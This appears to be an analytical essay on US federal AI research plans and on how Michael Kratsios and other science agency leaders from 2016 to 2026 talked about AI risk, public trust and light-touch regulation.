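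The new paragraph in the 2023 plan was blunter about the danger but less useful as a guide to research. It dropped the four lines of work from 2016 and said only that the risks were hard to quantify and needed more study. Other parts of the plan partly made up for this by calling for formal verification, better testing of large systems and metrics for "goal alignment". Even so, the two sentences from 2016 offered more concrete ideas to an official who wanted to fund work on long-term safety.

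The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 plan. OSTP requested comments on a 2025 edition, and one of the replies was the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI*. In July 2025 the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a new national research plan that would prioritize research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work inside), control and robustness. These priorities overlap with the 2016 list.

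Under the three-year schedule in the 2020 Act, a new plan was due by May 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by late 2026. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did not list it among its news items from May to October. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which may mean this one.

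That month the government did publish a short statement of its AI research priorities, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), alongside a request for $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. The priorities resemble the old strategies, covering basic methods, collaboration between people and AI, datasets, and standards. "Safety and security" has become "security and resilience", and the statement has no equivalent of the ethics strategy.

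## What did the committee's leaders say about risk, trust and regulation?

Michael Kratsios did most of the committee's public speaking on AI. He worried mainly that regulation would slow American companies, that authoritarian governments would misuse AI, and that the public wouldn't trust it. He doesn't seem to have discussed the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, although the research plan he signed in 2019 did.

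### The 2018 summit speech

Kratsios spoke to executives from about 40 companies at the White House summit on 10 May 2018. The White House kept reporters out but gave some of them his prepared text. According to the South China Morning Post's *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won’t get heavy hand*, he said that the government hadn't cut the lines before Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call, or regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off. "Erecting barriers to innovation does not stop the future," he said. "It makes the future move overseas."

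His main example was drones. He said they were delivering medicine in Africa, but because of American rules "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh" (Blackman, 2018, *Innovation, workers, and military advantage*). He also promised that the government would not dictate what companies researched, according to Gadgets 360 (2018).

Kratsios did concede one harm, saying that "to a certain degree, job displacement is inevitable" and that the government couldn't "sit idle, hoping eventually the market will sort it out". This was a change for the administration. A year earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had said that the prospect of AI replacing workers was "not even on my radar screen", as Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* noted. Kratsios proposed training and science education as the remedy.

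### How good was the argument?

Kratsios was right that companies sometimes move to avoid rules. Amazon had tested delivery drones in Canada and Britain after struggling to get permission at home. But moving abroad works best for avoiding rules about where companies may do research and testing, because a company still has to follow American rules on any product it sells in America.

The historical comparisons are weaker. They show that governments shouldn't regulate a technology before anyone has invented it, but by 2018 companies were already selling AI. An AI device that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had reached patients by passing a regulator's review, and the White House itself boasted about the recent approval at the summit.

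Congress later regulated both inventions. It put interstate telephone companies under federal regulation in 1910 and began regulating aircraft safety in 1926. Much of the aviation industry wanted the 1926 law, because crashes were putting off customers and investors. So the history of flight is at least as good an argument for regulating a technology once it is in use.

Waiting also assumes that people can learn from early failures. This was mostly true of aircraft, because a crash was local and investigators could study the wreckage. It is less clear for software that a company can release to millions of people at once, and waiting wouldn't work at all for an irreversible accident.

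Obama's officials had also warned against rushing to regulate AI. Kratsios's speech differed from their position mostly by leaving out their desire for assurance that systems would operate "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". That phrase comes from the 2016 research plan, whose text the Select Committee reprinted in 2019.

Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, asked for a national strategy with more government research money and better access to government data. He said privacy, cybersecurity, ethics and jobs were "worthy of careful analysis". Arvind Krishna, then IBM's head of research, said AI should be able to explain its conclusions "so people can trust it". Neither request was for less regulation, although Dean Garfield, who ran a trade group that represented IBM, Google and Amazon, was optimistic about the administration's plans to smooth the rules for drones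 and self-driving cars.

### The OECD principles

A year later Kratsios helped to commit the United States to a set of AI principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted in Paris in May 2019. Forty-two countries, including the United States, approved them, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019).

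Under the principles, which aren't legally binding, AI should benefit people, respect the rule of law, and be transparent, secure and safe. There should also be safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", which is about as close as the principles come to addressing control.

At the OECD's meeting, Kratsios announced American support for the organization's AI principles. He called AI "an essential tool" for growth and said it would also help workers and improve people's lives. The White House quoted this passage on its page about AI and American values. That page lists the priorities that the principles share with Trump's strategy: long-term research, the workforce, public trust and removing barriers to innovation. Safety isn't on the list, though the page says elsewhere that AI should be "understandable, trustworthy, robust, and safe".

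Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but thought joining was undeniably better than staying out, and credited Kratsios's influence. That seems fair, because the principles required very little but the administration's agreement wasn't certain. That same month, it had refused to back the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against online extremism.

### The case for light regulation in 2020

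Kratsios made his fullest case for light regulation in January 2020, when OMB published its draft guidance for regulators. He wrote a Bloomberg article on 7 January, spoke at the CES technology show in Las Vegas the next day, and testified to the Senate Commerce Committee a week later.

In the article, which White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020) excerpts, he called the choice between new technology and moral principles "a false choice". At the Senate hearing he named "light-touch regulation" as one of four pillars of technology policy, with research, workforce training and international work. Across these appearances he gave four main arguments:

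- **AI changes quickly.** Rules written now might not fit the technology in a few years, and would then stifle innovation, he said at CES, according to MeriTalk's Polit. This is a good reason to avoid rules about technical design. It's a weaker objection to rules about results, such as a maximum error rate, which can survive a change of method.
- **Uses differ.** Cars, drones and medical devices need "vastly different regulatory considerations", he wrote in a passage quoted by Rowe, in *Trump Administration AI principles aim at ensuring public trust*. But all three of these already had a federal regulator. The argument is less helpful for uses that don't.
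- **Regulators need better tools.** When Senator Maria Cantwell asked about deepfakes (realistic fake images and video), Kratsios told her that officials were "a little bit hamstringed" without technology to detect them. He said the same about detecting bias in algorithms. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future* (2023).
- **Democracies need to stay ahead.** The best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI, he wrote, was to keep America and its allies the top centers of innovation.

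He relied most on the last argument in his speeches, but it is incomplete. If American companies lead, they may have more influence over technical standards and what other countries buy, but that doesn't stop an authoritarian government from building its own surveillance systems, as China was already doing.

Kratsios accepted some regulation. He wrote that regulators "must consider fairness, transparency, safety, and security", and told the CES audience that it was "critical" for any framework to be fair. He also said that Washington couldn't "just start blindly putting out new rules" without consulting the public.

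OSTP's statement that week was harsher than Kratsios's article. The statement urged Europe to avoid "heavy-handed innovation-killing models", according to TechHQ's *US unveils ‘light touch’ approach to AI regulation*, while the article asked Europe to adopt principles that "embrace and shape innovation". An unnamed administration official also criticized cities that had banned facial recognition, saying that civil servants might break the law by unlocking their work phones. This was more a complaint about sloppy drafting than an argument against limiting police use of the technology.

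Knight (2020) warned in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* that the principles might deter regulation when many people thought it was increasingly necessary. Kratsios could reply that agencies were still free to regulate once they had justified doing so. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether agencies had the staff and the will to justify new rules, and most never published the plans OMB asked for.

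### Europe and the G7

The European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation on 19 February 2020. Kratsios criticized it the next day at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy* (2020), he said that it "clumsily" sorted AI into high-risk and not high-risk, with strict rules for the first group and almost none for the second. He preferred a spectrum to these two categories.

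He also made his clearest statement in favor of regulation, saying that some kinds of AI "will require heavy regulatory scrutiny" and that "we in the United States are prepared to do that".

Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, thought Kratsios was reading too much into a paper that created no rules. He added that Europe's two groups "aren't unusual buckets", since American regulators also apply special procedures to risky products such as medical devices. Agustin Huerta of Globant, a technology company, said the American side focused too much on leading the industry and too little on protecting people from bias.

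Kratsios had a point about the two groups, because an application just above the line would face every requirement and one just below it would face none. But any legal duty needs a threshold, and companies must be able to tell whether it applies to them, so the practical question is how many thresholds to have. Rademacher reported in *Kratsios Highlights Differences Between U.S. and E.U. Approaches to A.I* that Kratsios also worried that a "balkanization" of Western rules would help China.

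The same worry about China was one reason the administration joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group that France and Canada had proposed for experts to study AI and advise governments. The United States was the last G7 country to join, in May 2020. Kratsios told Fox News that the administration had held back because the plan was "overly focused on regulation" and gave too little attention to research and commercial use. He said the administration was comfortable with the result after years of negotiation. He also said China would not be able to join because it didn't meet the group's principles.

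Kratsios wrote in a 2020 article, extracted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), that China was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its coronavirus response. He had made a broader charge in Lisbon in November 2019, saying that China had built "an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology", according to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*.

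### Which risks did Kratsios take seriously?

Kratsios spoke at the National Press Club in Washington on 10 September 2019, and the full text is in Castro and Kratsios (2019), *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*. He said that "our future rests on getting AI right", then described the danger as authoritarian governments using AI to watch their people, limit free speech and violate rights. He spent much more of the speech on American leadership, with figures on companies, research papers and investment. He mentioned "public trust" once, near the end, as something to promote.

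He didn't mention AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or that people can't switch off, either then or in his opening statement to the Senate four months later. In his view, the danger came from people, such as foreign governments that misuse AI or regulators who hold it back.

Kratsios's use of "trust" is also ambiguous. The problem could be that people distrust good technology, which the government might solve with publicity and consultation, or that the technology doesn't deserve trust, in which case the government needs testing and perhaps rules. Kratsios paid some attention to the second problem by supporting research on making AI safer and easier to explain, but he usually presented trust as something that would help AI to spread.

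The White House page on American values comes slightly closer to the problem of AI systems having the wrong goals. It says DARPA's research would help counter attacks that "exploit flaws in AI system goals", though the harm in that case still comes from a human attacker.

### What the other leaders said

**Kelvin Droegemeier** gave his most detailed views in written answers to senators before his confirmation as OSTP director, published as Droegemeier, *Response to Written Question Submitted by Chairman Thune to Dr. Kelvin Droegemeier*. He wrote that public trust in AI was "crucial to safeguarding America's global leadership" and that new technology should reach the market "free from undue barriers", which was close to Kratsios's position. He also wrote that OSTP could help by making trustworthiness and less biased algorithms priorities for every agency that researched or used AI. This idea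 was more specific than most of what Kratsios said about trust, and it covered the government's own use of AI, which OMB's guidance on regulation did not.

In office, Kelvin Droegemeier mostly talked about AI as a field to fund. He told a scientific meeting in February 2019 that research would drive progress in AI (Rivers, 2019, *Kelvin Droegemeier*). That July, he told a House subcommittee that partnerships between government and companies needed more work (Edwards, 2019, *Kelvin Droegemeier Talks AI, STEM at House Subcommittee Hearing*).

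In the American Institute of Physics's *Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019* (2019), Droegemeier named AI among OSTP's 80 or more projects, alongside space weather and opioids. Speaking about university research, he praised the administration for removing barriers but wanted to keep rules that protect people, such as those on human research subjects, which he called "an appropriate burden". It's unclear whether he would have applied the same test to AI, and he probably left most AI policy to Kratsios.

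**France Córdova** of NSF was more direct about harms. In her written testimony for the January 2020 Senate hearing, she wrote that people could lose their jobs to automation, AI could create new security threats, and algorithms could be biased. Kratsios's opening statement at the same hearing did not include a list of harms.

Córdova's answer to each problem was research. She wrote that NSF was spending nearly $500 million a year on AI, including work on safety, security, robustness and explainability. It was also funding studies of how people and machines share tasks at work. When Cantwell asked about deepfakes, Córdova pointed to NSF's programs on cybersecurity and robust AI, and said the goal was "unbiased, fair, transparent, open, and ethical AI". She didn't take a position at that point on regulation, which is not part of NSF's role.

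**Sethuraman Panchanathan** took over NSF in June 2020, after most of the committee's main decisions. His later remarks were about opportunity. When NSF announced seven more AI research institutes in May 2023, he said they would help keep the country at the front of a global AI revolution.

When **Steven Walker** of DARPA announced the AI Next program in September 2018, he said that machines couldn't reason about context and that training them for every eventuality was "ultimately impossible". He wanted machines that could recognize new situations and adapt to them. The limits he described are a safety concern of a kind, since a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions is dangerous in a war. But his solution was more capable AI, which can create other safety problems.

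The views of **Peter Highnam** and **Victoria Coleman** are harder to determine. Each led DARPA for less than a year during Trump's first term. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews*, an official list of seven statements on AI, includes four by Kratsios, one by Córdova and none by Droegemeier or any head of DARPA. But the latest entry dates from November 2019, before Highnam, Coleman or Panchanathan took over, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they said nothing.

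### How the views have held up

Kratsios left government in 2021 and became a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, according to Hendrix (2025). Since returning as OSTP director in 2025, he has been blunter about international rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He rejected global governance again in New Delhi in February 2026.

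This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Kratsios never supported an international regulator, especially one in which China had a say. The OECD principles were voluntary, and the Global Partnership was a group of like-minded countries that could only advise.

Kratsios has changed how he talks about safety. In January 2020 he told senators that he wanted allies to write their own rules for the "safe and secure deployment of AI". In New Delhi in 2026, he recalled Vice President JD Vance's effort a year earlier to refocus the discussion "from safety to opportunity", and he kept that emphasis (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). But he still sees a place for some regulation. In December 2025 he said complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits.

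His prediction that light regulation would keep America ahead is hard to test, because American companies already led in 2019, when Europe had no AI law. By his count, 17 of the world's 32 AI startups worth over $1 billion were American that year. American companies still lead, but money, talent and computing power probably explain more of that lead than regulation does.

His complaint about Europe's two categories looks fairly sound in hindsight, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 has several risk levels, from banned uses through high-risk ones to those that only require disclosure.

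His preference for regulating AI one sector at a time has held up less well. A single chatbot can now write software, discuss a medical diagnosis and help with a legal contract, so no one sector's regulator is responsible for the underlying model. The EU added separate requirements for these general-purpose models. The second Trump administration has relied more on voluntary testing by a center at NIST.

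Deepfakes test his claim that regulators need better tools first. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires websites to remove them. Congress didn't wait for reliable detection, since a victim can usually say that an image is fake. The problem persisted in January 2026, when Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee and Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the government was in effect paying Elon Musk to give people access to "a child pornography machine", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.
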